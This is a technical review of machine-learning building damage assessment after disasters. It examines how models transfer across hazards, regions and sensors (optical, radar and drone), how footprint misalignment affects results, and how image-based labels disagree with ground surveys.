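Several models have failed on the 2017 Mexico City earthquake. The network that Dietrich and colleagues built for 10 m images had a damage score of zero there, even after training on other images of the same event. They attribute this to the resolution, because the damaged buildings were small and scattered through a dense city. But half-metre images did not help much. Kshirsagar, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Geographic Bias Analysis and Cross-Domain Generalization in Deep Learning-Based Building Damage Assessment*, tested the winning xView2 entry separately on 17 xBD locations. In Mexico City its F1 was zero for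 minor damage and for destroyed buildings, and 0.13 for major damage. The scatter may be part of the problem. Kshirsagar and colleagues cite a finding by Melamed and colleagues that the five best xView2 entries did well in heavily damaged areas but poorly on isolated damaged buildings.

The same tests show how much the hazard affects grading within one country. For destroyed buildings, F1 was between 0.77 and 0.94 after four US windstorms and between 0.04 and 0.30 after three US floods. Rarity explains only part of this gap. The floods destroyed few buildings, and a model learns little from a handful of examples, but Hurricane Michael also destroyed only about 3% of the buildings in its images and F1 was 0.77. Hurricane Harvey's floods destroyed 2%, and F1 was 0.30.

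Major flood damage was much easier to recognise, with an F1 of 0.75 to 0.89, probably because xBD's scale defines it by water or mud surrounding the building. The California fires had the opposite pattern, with an F1 of 0.89 for destroyed buildings and 0.30 for major damage. Presumably most houses that catch fire burn down, so few have intermediate damage.

### How a cue misleads in another region

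Kshirsagar and colleagues describe the typical US house in xBD as wood-framed with an asphalt roof, on fairly flat and open ground. The houses they describe in Nepal are brick and stone with terracotta tiles, irregular in shape and close together. A model that learned from Joplin to associate brown with broken roofs could mistake an intact tiled or rusty roof for a damaged one. Where people use plastic sheeting as ordinary roofing, a blue tarp may not be a sign of damage either.

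Housing density affects what appears around a building in an image. Valentijn and colleagues gave their model a crop 20% wider and taller than each building, because nearby debris or water is often informative. The extra strip shows mostly garden in a US suburb, but it can show a neighbour's wreckage in a crowded settlement.

Vegetation and light can also cause errors. In one image from Nepal, trees hid the water around a house, and the model graded major damage as no damage. In another, the light may have made a field look like water, and the model graded an undamaged house as having major damage.

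These differences confuse people too. In *Automated Building Segmentation and Damage Assessment from Satellite Images for Disaster Relief*, Yuan, Azimi and colleagues (2021) had six annotators grade about 8,000 buildings in Beira, Mozambique, after Cyclone Idai in 2019. The annotators did not consistently agree on minor and major damage, partly because xBD's definitions ignore regional building features. Even after merging the two grades, Yuan and colleagues had to leave out 882 buildings, about 11%, because the annotators disagreed about them. Some apparent model errors in a new region may therefore reflect uncertainty about the correct grade.

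### The Joplin and Nepal experiments

Valentijn and colleagues ran the most detailed early test of transfer between hazards and regions. Most of them worked at 510, an initiative of the Netherlands Red Cross, and they wanted a model that could grade damage from a new disaster without labels from it. They used 175,289 buildings from 13 xBD disasters and left out the fires and the earthquake. Their model uses separate image networks to process the crops from before and after the disaster, then combines the outputs in further layers to produce a damage grade. The building outlines come from xBD, so the scores measure only damage grading.

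The test set was a fixed 10% of the buildings in Joplin, and only the training data changed. AUC here measures how well the model ranks destroyed buildings above all others.

| Training data | Macro F1 | AUC | Recall, minor | Recall, major | Recall, destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joplin itself | 0.787 | 0.990 | 0.705 | 0.516 | 0.907 |
| Four other wind disasters | 0.733 | 0.984 | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.700 |
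| Moore tornado only | 0.627 | 0.981 | 0.425 | 0.368 | 0.559 |
| Seven mixed disasters | 0.485 | 0.963 | 0.075 | 0.116 | 0.807 |
| Hurricane Matthew only | 0.225 | 0.667 | 0.775 | 0.516 | 0.007 |

The model trained on four other wind disasters reached 93% of the macro F1 of the model trained on Joplin. Most of its mistakes underestimated the damage, and in the mapped part of the town they were mainly along the edges of the tornado's path, where the damage is ambiguous.

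The model trained on seven mixed disasters had a far lower macro F1, but its AUC was still 0.963. It rarely assigned the two middle grades correctly. A simplified example shows how this can happen. A model gives four houses severity scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, in the right order from undamaged to destroyed. With boundaries between the grades at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, it grades all four correctly. If the boundaries learned from other disasters are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, it grades three houses as undamaged and one as destroyed. The AUC stays the same because the order hasn't changed, but recall for minor and major damage falls from 1 to 0.

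A model can therefore still rank buildings well by damage in a new disaster when its class boundaries no longer fit, which helps because boundaries are easier to correct. The experiment supports this only for destroyed buildings, since the AUC does not test whether the model ranks minor damage above none. A rescue team might even prefer the mixed model, because it found 81% of the destroyed buildings, compared with 70% for the wind model. But Valentijn and colleagues do not report precision, so the mixed model may also have raised more false alarms.

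The seven disasters included no tornado, which may have contributed more to the low macro F1 than the added floods, volcano and tsunami did. When Valentijn and colleagues added a flood to the four wind disasters, macro F1 fell only from 0.733 to 0.717.

No model trained on another disaster worked on the Nepal floods. A model trained on Nepal had a macro F1 of only 0.482, and the best one trained elsewhere, on the US Midwest floods, had 0.258. That is 53% of the Nepal-trained model's score, but this percentage overstates how well the Midwest model transferred. About 74% of the test buildings are undamaged, so a program that marked every building as undamaged would have a macro F1 of about 0.21.

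In Nepal the ranking failed as well. AUC was 0.920 for the home model and between 0.395 and 0.732 for the others. A value below 0.5 means that destroyed buildings tended to rank below the rest. These figures are rough because the recall values imply that the test set held only about 19 destroyed buildings. Still, adding more floods or a tsunami to the training data did not help, nor did training on the seven mixed disasters.

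Valentijn and colleagues think that flood damage in Nepal looked unlike damage elsewhere, whereas the training data included damage much like Joplin's. Because nobody can know in advance which past disaster will most resemble the new one, they recommend training on all disasters with the same type of damage.

### Why studies disagree about hazard and region

Valentijn and colleagues found no link between AUC and the type of hazard or the region, and they called their Joplin result the first evidence that such models can work in an emergency without new labels. Later studies, however, stress large drops in performance on unseen disasters. The conflict comes partly from reading the AUC finding too broadly. It rests on 13 models, each trained and tested on a single disaster, so it reflects how difficult each disaster is and doesn't show that a model trained on one hazard or region will work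 as well on another.

The choice of metric explains more. Thirteen points are few, and most of the AUCs are above 0.9, which leaves little room for a pattern. Macro F1 from the same 13 models does show one:

| Damage type | Macro F1, each disaster | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | 0.372, 0.466, 0.482, 0.538 | 0.92 |
| Wind | 0.542, 0.577, 0.740, 0.787, 0.802 | 0.97 |

Every wind disaster scored above every flood. If hazard made no difference, this order would occur by chance about once in 126 times. Some of the gap is due to rare classes, since two of the floods have almost no buildings in one or two grades. But minor damage was not rare in Nepal. It affected 13% of the buildings there, and the model trained on Nepal found only 1% of those. Hazard seems to have a clear effect on grading and a much weaker one on ranking destroyed buildings.

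The number of classes matters for the same reason. Nitsche and colleagues tested a single ResNet34 network on Benson and Ecker's three small groups of unseen events. F1 for separating damaged buildings from undamaged ones was 0.871 on the usual xBD test and averaged 0.861 on unseen events, while F1 for major damage fell from 0.765 to 0.509. Nitsche and colleagues conclude that the two-class task has no generalization gap. Their own comparison uses the slightly higher scores of a larger ensemble as its baseline.

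That conclusion depends on which events they held out: three tornadoes, three wildfires, one volcano and one tsunami. There was no flood, hurricane or earthquake among them. A wider choice gives a less comfortable result. Bouchard, Rancourt and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer Learning for Building Damage Assessment from Satellite Imagery*, list scores for 18 xBD disasters, apparently from models trained on the remaining ones, before and after fine-tuning on the disaster in question. They used two classes and counted minor damage as undamaged. Ten of the disasters show the range:

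| Disaster | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Rosa fire, California | 0.924 | 0.920 |
| Portugal wildfire | 0.493 | 0.540 |
| Pinery bushfire, Australia | 0.405 | 0.498 |
| Joplin tornado | 0.889 | 0.853 |
| Hurricane Michael, US | 0.094 | 0.850 |
| Hurricane Matthew, Haiti | 0.697 | 0.702 |
| Hurricane Florence, US | 0.792 | 0.931 |
| Hurricane Harvey, US | 0.372 | 0.402 |
| Nepal floods | 0.472 | 0.646 |
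| Mexico City earthquake | 0.010 | 0.027 |

Merging the grades doesn't guarantee a good map. Neither hazard nor region predicts these scores well, which gives Valentijn and colleagues some support. Florence and Harvey were both US hurricanes with heavy flooding, but one scored more than twice as high as the other. Hurricane Matthew in Haiti scored far above Hurricane Michael in Florida.

The scores after fine-tuning help separate unfamiliar disasters from difficult ones. Hurricane Michael was unfamiliar, since fine-tuning on some labels raised its score from 0.094 to 0.850. The fires in Portugal and Australia, Hurricane Harvey and the Mexico City earthquake remained difficult after fine-tuning, so a better choice of past disasters would probably not have made those maps accurate.

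### From one disaster to another

Training on a single disaster makes it easier to see what transfers. Valentijn and colleagues review earlier earthquake studies, which found that success depended heavily on which earthquake a model was trained on and which it was tested on. For the best pair, a model by Xu and colleagues was 92% as accurate as when it was trained on the test earthquake itself.

In Dietrich and colleagues' single-event tests at 10 m per pixel, transfer worked between two wildfires but not between two hurricanes. The scores for damage alone show the contrast most clearly:

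| Training data | Santa Rosa fire | Hurricane Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| One disaster of the same type | 0.868 | 0.055 |
| Many other disasters | 0.833 | 0.385 |
| Many disasters, including the tested one | 0.956 | 0.615 |

Training on one other California fire was at least as useful for assessing damage from the Santa Rosa fire as training on a large and varied collection of disasters. Burnt neighbourhoods look alike even in coarse images. For Hurricane Matthew, training on Hurricane Michael alone was almost useless, while a wider collection helped a good deal.

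The fire pair stays within California while the hurricane pair goes from Florida to Haiti, so the contrast does not prove that models transfer between fires but not between hurricanes. The definition of damage may also contribute. Dietrich and colleagues count minor damage as damage, so about 80% of the buildings in their Hurricane Matthew images are labeled damaged. Under Bouchard and colleagues' definition the share is about 28%, and Matthew was one of their better transfers.

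Valentijn and colleagues tested the opposite direction, from Haiti to the United States. On Joplin, models trained on the Moore tornado, the Tuscaloosa tornado or Hurricane Michael had a macro F1 of 0.58 to 0.63, compared with 0.225 for the model trained on Hurricane Matthew. All four training sets came from wind disasters, so the type of hazard can't explain the difference. Matthew's unusual share of minor damage explains part of it, because the model rated most undamaged houses in Joplin as damaged. But a different share of classes should leave the model's ranking of buildings mostly intact, and its AUC of 0.667 was also much lower than the others, so the appearance of buildings or damage must have differed as well. Adding Matthew to the three US disasters still raised macro F1 from 0.715 to 0.733, which shows that a disaster can be a poor training set alone and still improve a model when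 combined with others.

### Beira, Beirut and the Ahr Valley

Yuan and colleagues tested the winning xView2 entry on regions that xBD doesn't cover, using images of Beira and of Beirut after the port explosion of 2020. Its F1 for finding buildings was 0.62 to 0.67, compared with about 0.86 on xBD. Houses in Beira are much smaller than the average house in xBD, and many stand in tight clusters.

Grading was worse. In Praia Nova, a district of Beira, intersection over union was 50% for damaged buildings but only 4% for undamaged ones and 5% for destroyed ones. The model graded most buildings as damaged, which was correct for the majority but useless for distinguishing levels of damage. In Beirut, the figure for destroyed buildings was 29%, rising to 57% with a single network trained on a mixture of sharp and blurred xBD images. Only 40 of the 1,307 buildings there were destroyed, so a few large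 buildings could change this figure considerably.

Yuan and colleagues then trained their networks further on part of Beira. One network's F1 for finding buildings rose from 0.66 to between 0.70 and 0.73 in other parts of the city but fell from 0.62 to 0.60 in Beirut. A second network's intersection over union for destroyed buildings in Beirut fell from 43% to 28%. Learning the appearance of Beira made the networks worse in Beirut, although the change from a cyclone to an explosion may have contributed.

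Nitsche and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion about transfer from their test on the 2021 floods in Germany's Ahr Valley. Their model had an F1 of 0.25 for separating damaged from undamaged buildings and 0.03 for destroyed ones. Training on half of the valley's images raised the two-class score only to 0.27. The reference labels, from the Copernicus mapping service, had no class for unaffected buildings, and annotators had left some buildings unlabelled and labelled others in batches.

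### Is there a geographic bias?

Kshirsagar and colleagues argue that geography and building style matter more than the amount of training data. Their main evidence is Nepal, which has the most training images of their 17 locations and, they say, the worst results. But in their own figures, the winning entry's average F1 over the four damage grades was higher in Nepal (about 0.57) than in Mexico City (0.27), Guatemala (0.25) or the Sunda tsunami (0.21). They suggest steep terrain, dense building and unfamiliar roofs as causes of poor results, but didn't measure any of these separately. Their tests were also in-domain, so the results show where grading is hard but don't measure how well a model transfers.

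Comparing regions hit by the same hazard gives a better indication of whether region matters. After wind disasters, the winning entry's F1 for major damage was 0.84 to 0.88 in four US states and 0.37 in Haiti. For destroyed buildings, it was 0.77 to 0.94 in the United States and 0.54 in Haiti. Class rarity can't explain Haiti's low F1 for major damage, because a larger share of buildings had major damage there than in any of the US storms. For wildfires, F1 for destroyed buildings was 0.89 in California, 0.72 in South Australia and 0.63 in Portugal. Region probably matters, though less reliable labels in unfamiliar places could produce a similar pattern.

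### One model per hazard or one for all

If damage looks different after each hazard, a separate model for each may seem the obvious answer. Nitsche and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a universal model on xBD's floods alone and comparing the two versions on flood images:

| F1 on flood images | Universal model | Flood model |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.834 | 0.799 |
| Minor damage | 0.542 | 0.563 |
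| Major damage | 0.731 | 0.791 |
| Destroyed | 0.462 | 0.502 |
| Damaged or undamaged | 0.848 | 0.828 |

The flood model was better at grading damage but slightly worse at detecting whether a building was damaged. This was an in-domain test, so the advantage might not carry over to a new flood.

A specialised model also has less training data. xBD contains one earthquake, two tsunamis and two volcanic eruptions, so an earthquake model trained on it would learn only from the Mexico City earthquake.

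Hafner, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *DisasterAdaptiveNet*, offer a compromise: a single network that receives the type of disaster as an extra input. It uses a technique called feature-wise linear modulation. Inside the network, each channel c holds a map of how strongly some visual feature is present. The disaster type d determines a scale γ and a shift β for each channel:

new feature = γ_c(d) × old feature + β_c(d)

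A feature that responds to standing water could then count heavily after a flood and hardly at all after a wildfire. The rest of the network is shared across hazards, so it can learn about buildings and shadows from every disaster. Hafner and colleagues tested this network on xBD's sharp images, using entire events held out of training, and it generalized better than several competing methods.

Dietrich and colleagues did not find the same benefit at 10 m. On unseen events, DisasterAdaptiveNet scored 0.756 for damage, while the same design without the disaster type scored 0.796. They suspect that knowing the hazard mainly helps separate minor from major damage, whose definitions depend on the disaster, but they had merged those two grades. The flood model fits this explanation, since it improved the grading of damage but not the two-class decision. Specialisation by hazard therefore seems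 most worthwhile when responders need several grades of damage.

It also requires someone to name the hazard, which is not always simple. Valentijn and colleagues class Hurricane Michael as a wind disaster, while Nitsche and colleagues group it with floods. A hurricane can cause both wind and flood damage in the same town, so a single label for the whole event can be wrong for some streets. An explosion such as Beirut's has no matching category in xBD.

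*HASTE* (2026) describes a platform that trains a small model on each new scene. An analyst labels some areas of the image taken after the disaster, and the model learns from those labels and grades the rest. The platform and its predecessors have supported more than 30 disaster responses since 2023. The model doesn't need earlier training on the same hazard or region, but it can't produce a map until someone has labelled part of the scene.

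## A different sensor: radar, pixel size, alignment and what each view shows

A damage-assessment service may not know for days after a disaster which sensor will supply its images, even though the hazard and region are known. A service whose model was trained on sharp optical photographs may instead receive a radar image, a free image with 10 m pixels, or a drone mosaic with 2 cm pixels. Each of these changes the model's input, even when the hazard and the houses are familiar. The sensor also affects the reference labels, because people grade the same house differently depending on the image they see.

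### Which image arrives first

After the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, sharp optical images came first. *The EEFIT Remote Sensing Reconnaissance Mission for the February 2023 Turkey Earthquakes* (Voelker, Milillo and colleagues, 2024) dates the images used for the Copernicus and Microsoft damage maps to 7–9 February, one to three days after the shocks. Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites supplied an image on 10 February, and Argentina's SAOCOM radar satellites supplied one on 20 February. But cloud left gaps in the optical coverage. *Integrating post-event very high resolution SAR imagery and machine learning* reports that Copernicus needed several images to cover some areas completely and used images taken as late as 12 February.

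Radar works through cloud, but a radar satellite still has to pass overhead. A magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck central Myanmar on 28 March 2025. ESA's *Sentinel 1 radar image compared to interferogram* (2025) reports that one Sentinel-1 satellite had imaged the country the day before and another returned on 2 April. The first image was an ideal "before" picture, but Sentinel-1 took no "after" picture until five days after the earthquake. A damage map by the Earth Observatory of Singapore, covering about 158,000 km², used radar data from the evening of 3 April, according to MIMU's *Damage Proxy Maps (for field use and further analysis)* (2025).

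Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Now you see it, Now you don't* that commercial satellite images can be expensive and that military ones may have limits on sharing. A local agency can fly its own drones, usually the day after the disaster, but aviation rules may close the airspace.

### What a radar image records

A radar satellite sends pulses down at an angle and records how long each echo takes to return and how strong it is (the backscatter). Calm water and smooth roads reflect the pulse away from the satellite, so they look dark. A wall and the street in front of it form a corner that reflects the pulse straight back, so an intact building often appears as a bright line on the side facing the satellite. When the building collapses, the corner disappears and the rubble scatters the pulse in many directions. The resulting change in brightness depends on the direction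 of the walls, the materials and the neighbouring buildings, so a model can't learn a single pattern that identifies every collapsed house.

Radar also puts things in unexpected places. It locates objects by their distance from the satellite, and the top of a building is closer to the satellite than its base. The top therefore appears shifted towards the satellite by

shift = height / tan(angle between the beam and the vertical)

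At 45 degrees, a building 15 m high leans 15 m across the image, over the street or the house next door. The direction of the lean depends on the orbit, because satellites travelling north and south view the building from opposite sides. Dietrich and colleagues therefore looked for radar images from the same orbit direction before and after each xBD disaster. They found no such pair for Hurricane Matthew and had to use images from opposite directions.

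Many radar damage maps don't use brightness at all. A radar echo has a phase, its position within the cycle of the wave, and the phase shifts if the reflecting surface moves by even a fraction of a wavelength, which is a few centimetres for Sentinel-1. Coherence measures how well the pattern of echoes from one spot matches on two dates:

γ = |Σ a·b*| / √(Σ|a|² × Σ|b|²)

Here a and b are the complex values of the same pixel on the two dates, combining strength and phase, and b* is the complex conjugate of b. The sums run over a small window of pixels, and the result lies between 0 and 1. A city that stays the same has high coherence. Suppose a block has a coherence of 0.8 between two images taken before an earthquake, and 0.3 between an image taken before it and one taken after. The drop of 0.5 is a sign of damage, and a map of such drops is called a damage proxy map.

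The comparison is fair only if the two pairs of images span similar lengths of time, because growing plants, wet soil and building work also lower coherence. Voelker and colleagues had three SAOCOM images for their own map of part of the Turkish earthquake zone. The images in the pair that spanned the earthquake were taken 224 days apart, and those in the comparison pair only 8 days apart. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch, which would tend to exaggerate the damage.

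### Combining a photograph with a radar image

The BRIGHT Challenge gave teams an optical image from before each disaster and a radar image from after it. The simplest way to use both is to stack them, adding the radar image as a fourth channel to the optical image's red, green and blue. Each filter in the network's first layer then computes a weighted sum over a small patch of all four channels.

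This works for colours because the edge of a roof is in the same place in red, green and blue. It works badly for radar, where the edge may be a bright line several metres away or may not appear at all. The second-placed team argued that stacking forces the first filters to blend two unrelated kinds of signal, which can weaken both. The top two teams each processed the images in separate streams and combined them later. Chen and colleagues report what each step contributed, in mAP:

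| Input and design | Winner, on the two unseen events | Second-placed team, on its own validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Optical image only | 0.041 | 0.093 |
| Radar image only | – | 0.002 |
| Both, stacked as channels | 0.054 | 0.120 |
| Both, in separate streams | 0.110 | 0.264 |

The optical image was taken before the disaster, so a model that uses only this image can outline the buildings but has to guess their damage classes. Stacking scored only 0.013 higher on the unseen events, which suggests that the stacked network made little use of the radar image. Using separate streams doubled the score.

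Separate streams may not account for all of the winner's improvement, because the same design step also split the task into finding buildings and then grading them. The second-placed team's comparison isolates the effect better, since it mainly changed where the model combined the two images, but its validation data came from familiar disasters. The results agree closely enough that stacking the images looks like a poor choice in either case.

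Both teams relied on the optical image to find buildings and used the radar image mainly as evidence of damage. The second-placed team initialized the layer joining the optical and radar streams so that it passed the optical features through unchanged. Training then gradually added as much radar information as proved useful. Another component added a correction based on the differences between the two streams, multiplied by a factor that started near zero. If the radar image was too noisy to help, the network could keep relying mainly on the optical image.

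Both teams started with image encoders pretrained on large collections of ordinary photographs, but no comparable resource exists for damage in radar images. So every team still had to learn what damage looks like in radar from BRIGHT's 14 training events alone.

### Is radar better or worse than optical imagery?

Ainscoe and colleagues found radar useful on its own, despite the near-zero score for radar alone above. In *Earthquake damage mapped more comprehensively and accurately by radar satellites* (2025), they compared their radar damage proxy maps of the 2023 Turkish earthquakes with maps from very sharp optical images and checked both against ground observations. The radar maps had an F1 of 0.47. The optical maps, made with an advanced machine-learning method and by visual interpretation, scored 0.24, 0.23 and 0.15.

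A plausible reason is that damage under an unbroken roof barely shows in a photograph, while a tilt or drop of a few centimetres can change the radar phase. But an F1 of 0.47 is still low, and means that more than half of the places flagged as damaged were sound, or the map missed more than half of the damage, or both. The radar maps were more dependable for totals. Their pattern of damage correlated strongly with ground observations at every scale from neighbourhoods of about 1 km² to provinces of about 10,000 km².

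Dietrich and colleagues found optical imagery far better than radar when both had 10 m pixels. They trained their U-Net on each kind of image alone and on the two together:

| Images from before and after | In-domain score | Unseen events |
|---|---|---|
| Radar only (Sentinel-1) | 0.478 | 0.399 |
| Optical only (Sentinel-2) | 0.756 | 0.677 |
| Both | 0.761 | 0.710 |

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Dietrich and colleagues used only the strength of the radar echoes, and they name coherence as a promising addition. Most of their disasters were fires, floods and storms, which change the colour of the ground. Annotators labelled xBD from optical photographs, so if a radar map correctly marks a building that has collapsed under an intact roof, that counts as a false alarm. Ainscoe and colleagues avoided this problem by using ground observations.

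The same difficulty affects radar models trained on labels made from optical images. *Integrating post-event very high resolution SAR imagery and machine learning* describes a model that classifies individual buildings in sharp radar images of Kahramanmaraş, using damage labels that Copernicus analysts made from optical images. Such a model cannot easily learn about damage that the analysts could not see in those images.

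The table also shows that radar alone and optical imagery alone each lost 0.079 when the events were new, while the combination lost only 0.051. Dietrich and colleagues suspect that on familiar disasters the network relies on each event's particular colours, which leaves radar little to add. Those colours are less reliable on a new disaster, so radar helps more.

### Ten-metre pixels

Sentinel-2's free optical images cover the whole world every few days, so they are often available when sharper ones are not. Their usefulness depends on how the damage is spread. The table gives results by disaster for Dietrich and colleagues' network, which used radar and optical images together and whose training data included other images of the same event.

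| Disaster | Finding buildings | Grading damage |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Rosa wildfire | 0.575 | 0.956 |
| Hurricane Florence | 0.485 | 0.913 |
| SoCal fire | 0.548 | 0.855 |
| Palu tsunami | 0.643 | 0.834 |
| Hurricane Harvey | 0.616 | 0.806 |
| Guatemala volcano | 0.484 | 0.665 |
| Midwest floods | 0.530 | 0.647 |
| Hurricane Matthew | 0.423 | 0.615 |
| Hurricane Michael | 0.566 | 0.609 |
| Mexico City earthquake | 0.648 | 0.000 |

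Fire and flooding can change a whole district at once, and a district is many pixels wide. The hurricane scores fit this pattern. They were above 0.8 for Florence and Harvey, which flooded large areas, and about 0.6 for Matthew and Michael, where wind did much of the damage, roof by roof.

The model's best score for finding buildings was in Mexico City, but it scored zero there for grading the small, scattered damage. Dietrich and colleagues note that people can't see this damage in the images either, so more training data would not help. The overall score for the earthquake was still 0.194, all of it from finding buildings, so a reader who saw only that figure might think the model had detected some damage.

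Coarse images can be surprisingly good where damage is extensive. Dietrich and colleagues applied their network to the January 2025 Palisades fire in Los Angeles, which was not in its training data, and found that the resulting map closely resembled the official damage assessment. They could compare the two only by eye because the data behind the official assessment were not public. The images were from 1 and 7 February, so the test is better evidence of what the sensor can resolve than of how soon a map could have been ready.

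### Drone images

Drone images have the opposite problem, because their pixels can be far smaller than those a satellite model was trained on. Pixel size also varies from flight to flight. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions*, ran a damage model on drone images from Hurricanes Debby and Helene in Florida in 2024. The pixels measured 1.65 cm at Mayo, 4.51 cm at Branford and 25.3 cm at Dekle Beach. The Dekle Beach pixels were so large because the field team had shrunk the image to send it over a weak wireless connection.

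When the full image became available, the researchers ran the model again, and the labels changed for 38 of the scene's 46 buildings (82.6%). The model had been trained on drone images with pixels of a few centimetres. Even a model built for drones can therefore receive unfamiliar images from them, for reasons unrelated to the disaster.

A network is sensitive to pixel size because its filters have a fixed width in pixels. In a satellite image with 50 cm pixels, a filter seven pixels wide covers 3.5 m of ground, enough to include the edge of a roof and some of the ground beside it. In a drone image with 2 cm pixels, the same filter covers 14 cm, less than one roof tile. Later layers combine the outputs of many filters, but they learned to do so at the pixel size of the training images.

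In *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) give two reasons against reusing a satellite model on drone images. The images differ in scale, and people grade the same buildings differently in the two kinds of image, so a satellite model has learned a different standard of damage. Shrinking the drone image until its pixels match the satellite's addresses the difference in scale but not the difference in grading. It also discards the detail that made the drone flight worthwhile.

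Researchers trained eight networks on drone images from six disasters, including Hurricane Ian and the Kilauea eruption, and tested them on images from four others: Hurricanes Michael and Idalia, the Mayfield tornado and a Florida wildfire. The best network, a U-Net with an added mechanism that gives more weight to the relevant parts of an image, had a macro F1 of 0.511 over five classes, one of which is for outlines with no building inside. Random guessing would score 0.175. Even images as sharp as these are evidently not enough for accurate grading of an unseen disaster.

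One of the weaker networks used a pretraining method designed to handle many pixel sizes. Pretraining raised its macro F1 from 0.310 to 0.382, but a simpler network trained only on drone images still scored much higher.

### When the footprint lies over the wrong roof

A two-step system needs the building footprints to line up with the image. Suppose houses 10 m wide stand in a row with 2 m gaps. If the footprints are 7 m too far east, each one covers 3 m of its own house, 2 m of the gap and 5 m of the house next door, so the model grades more of the neighbour's roof than of the intended one. If the damage is uniform along the street, nobody will notice the error, but if one house has collapsed among sound ones, the collapse can be recorded at the wrong address.

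Errors of this size are common. When a satellite takes a photograph at 20 degrees from vertical, the roof of a 15 m building appears about 5 m away from its base, so roofs don't match even an accurate map of the ground. The displacement is much larger in radar images. The organisers of the BRIGHT Challenge aligned every pair of images before release, and Chen and colleagues caution that responders would have to do this themselves under time pressure. Automatic alignment of sharp optical and radar images leaves errors of several metres, about the size of a small house. Models therefore got their low scores on the challenge's unseen disasters with better-aligned images than responders may have.

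xBD has an alignment fault of its own. Dietrich and colleagues discovered that in the version with map coordinates, the building outlines are in the right place but the images are shifted. Researchers who use only xBD's images never notice, since the outlines fit the images in pixel coordinates. Anyone who adds images from another satellite would pair buildings with the wrong ground. Dietrich and colleagues corrected the shift by using the outlines as reference points. They also told the network to ignore a margin of three pixels, about 12 m, around each building during training. When they ignored the same margin in the test, the score for finding buildings rose from 0.597 to 0.891 in-domain and from 0.502 to 0.722 on unseen events. Much of the apparent failure to find buildings at this resolution is therefore uncertainty about where their edges are.

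*Challenges and Research Directions* reports a test of how misaligned building footprints affect a model's labels on drone imagery. At Dekle Beach, the researchers moved 46 footprints into place by hand, by an average of about 31 pixels. They ran the model with the misaligned footprints and again with the corrected ones, and the labels differed for 18 of the 46 buildings, or 39.1%. Manzini, Perali and Murphy write that misalignment "degraded model performance by at least 39.1%", but the researchers did not compare either set of labels with reference labels, so the figure does not measure a loss of performance.

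A changed label may have gone from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong label to another. If 18 labels changed, misalignment made at most 18 correct labels wrong. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy lost at Dekle Beach, in percentage points, so "at least" should be "at most".

Manzini, Perali and Murphy provide a better estimate in their test on 4,092 buildings. The best network's macro F1 was 0.511 with aligned footprints and 0.492 with unaligned ones, a loss of about 4%. The second-best network lost the same amount, from 0.498 to 0.479. Misalignment was therefore a modest problem on average in these drone images. However, an average over 12 mosaics can hide a few places where the shift was large. A model that often misgrades buildings even with aligned footprints also has fewer correct labels to lose.

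### The same buildings in drone and satellite images

Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues tested whether people give a building the same damage grade from a drone image and a satellite image. They used 15,814 buildings that appear in both kinds of image after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey, nine tenths from Ian. The drone images already had labels on xBD's four-grade scale. Eighty-three annotators labelled the satellite images on the same scale, using the same building outlines, and reviewers checked their work without seeing the drone images or their labels. Each satellite image was taken between five days before the drone flight and two days after it.

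Most buildings appeared in more than one satellite image, so how often the satellite and drone labels disagreed depends on which image is used. With the satellite image taken closest in time to the drone flight, the labels disagreed for 32% of buildings. Choosing a satellite label that matched the drone's wherever one existed lowered the rate to 29%, and choosing a mismatched label wherever one existed raised it to 36%.

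Where the labels disagreed, it was mostly because annotators saw more damage in the drone images. They found a little over twice as many buildings with major damage in the drone images as in the satellite images, and about 40% more with minor damage. (The paper states that satellites under-report major damage by 120% to 133%, which is possible only if the percentages are relative to the satellite count.) The counts of destroyed buildings differed by less than 5%. A hole in a roof may be hard to see at 50 cm per pixel, even though a missing house is obvious.

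Two satellite images of the same building had different labels in only 7.4% of cases, so Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues conclude that ordinary inconsistency among the satellite labels can't explain the gap. This is probably right, but 7.4% may be too low because reviewers looked at all the satellite labels for a building together and changed about 24% of annotations at this stage, which would tend to make the labels agree. The study also covers only hurricanes, and the annotators had no pre-storm images, which might have helped them spot minor damage.

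For accuracy scores, the consequence is that a high score measures agreement with one kind of image. Let A be the share of buildings on which a model agrees with the satellite labels, and B the share on which the satellite labels agree with the drone labels. The model's agreement with the drone labels then lies between

A + B − 1 and 1 − |A − B|

With A = 0.90 and B = 0.68, the model's agreement with the drone labels lies between 0.58 and 0.78. If the model improves until it matches every satellite label, A is 1 and its agreement with the drone labels is exactly 0.68. The improvement could therefore raise or lower its agreement with the drone labels, and we can't tell which from the satellite test.

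Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues question the value of a 10-percentage-point gain on image labels because it is smaller than the 29% disagreement between drone and satellite labels. This goes a little too far, since a gain on buildings that look the same in both views, such as destroyed houses, is probably real. Their warning applies most to the middle grades. They also caution against training on satellite images with drone labels, because the model would learn to predict damage that its images don't show.

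### Comparisons with ground surveys

Drone labels can also be wrong, because an inspector on the ground can see cracked columns and flooded rooms that aren't visible from above. None of the 11 aerial and satellite damage datasets that Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues reviewed, including xBD and BRIGHT, has labels from ground inspections. Benchmark scores on xBD and BRIGHT therefore measure how well models reproduce the judgment of people looking at images.

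In *Complementarity of Field and Remote Sensing Based Damage Assessments* (2024), Buznego Puerto, van den Homberg and colleagues compared three assessments of Antakya, one of the cities worst hit by the 2023 earthquakes. An automated assessment that the Netherlands Red Cross made from February images identified only 59% of the damage that the Turkish environment ministry's inspectors found on site. People who examined April images by eye identified 24% more damage than the automated assessment, or about 73% of the ministry's figure. Some of that increase may have come from buildings that came down between February and April.

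So even careful human viewers working with later images missed about a quarter of the damage, and a better model would face the same limit. Part of the gap arises because satellite assessments are based on the state of the roof, while the inspectors judged whether people could still use the building. The number of families who need shelter depends on whether their homes are usable, so an estimate based on a satellite map will tend to be too low.

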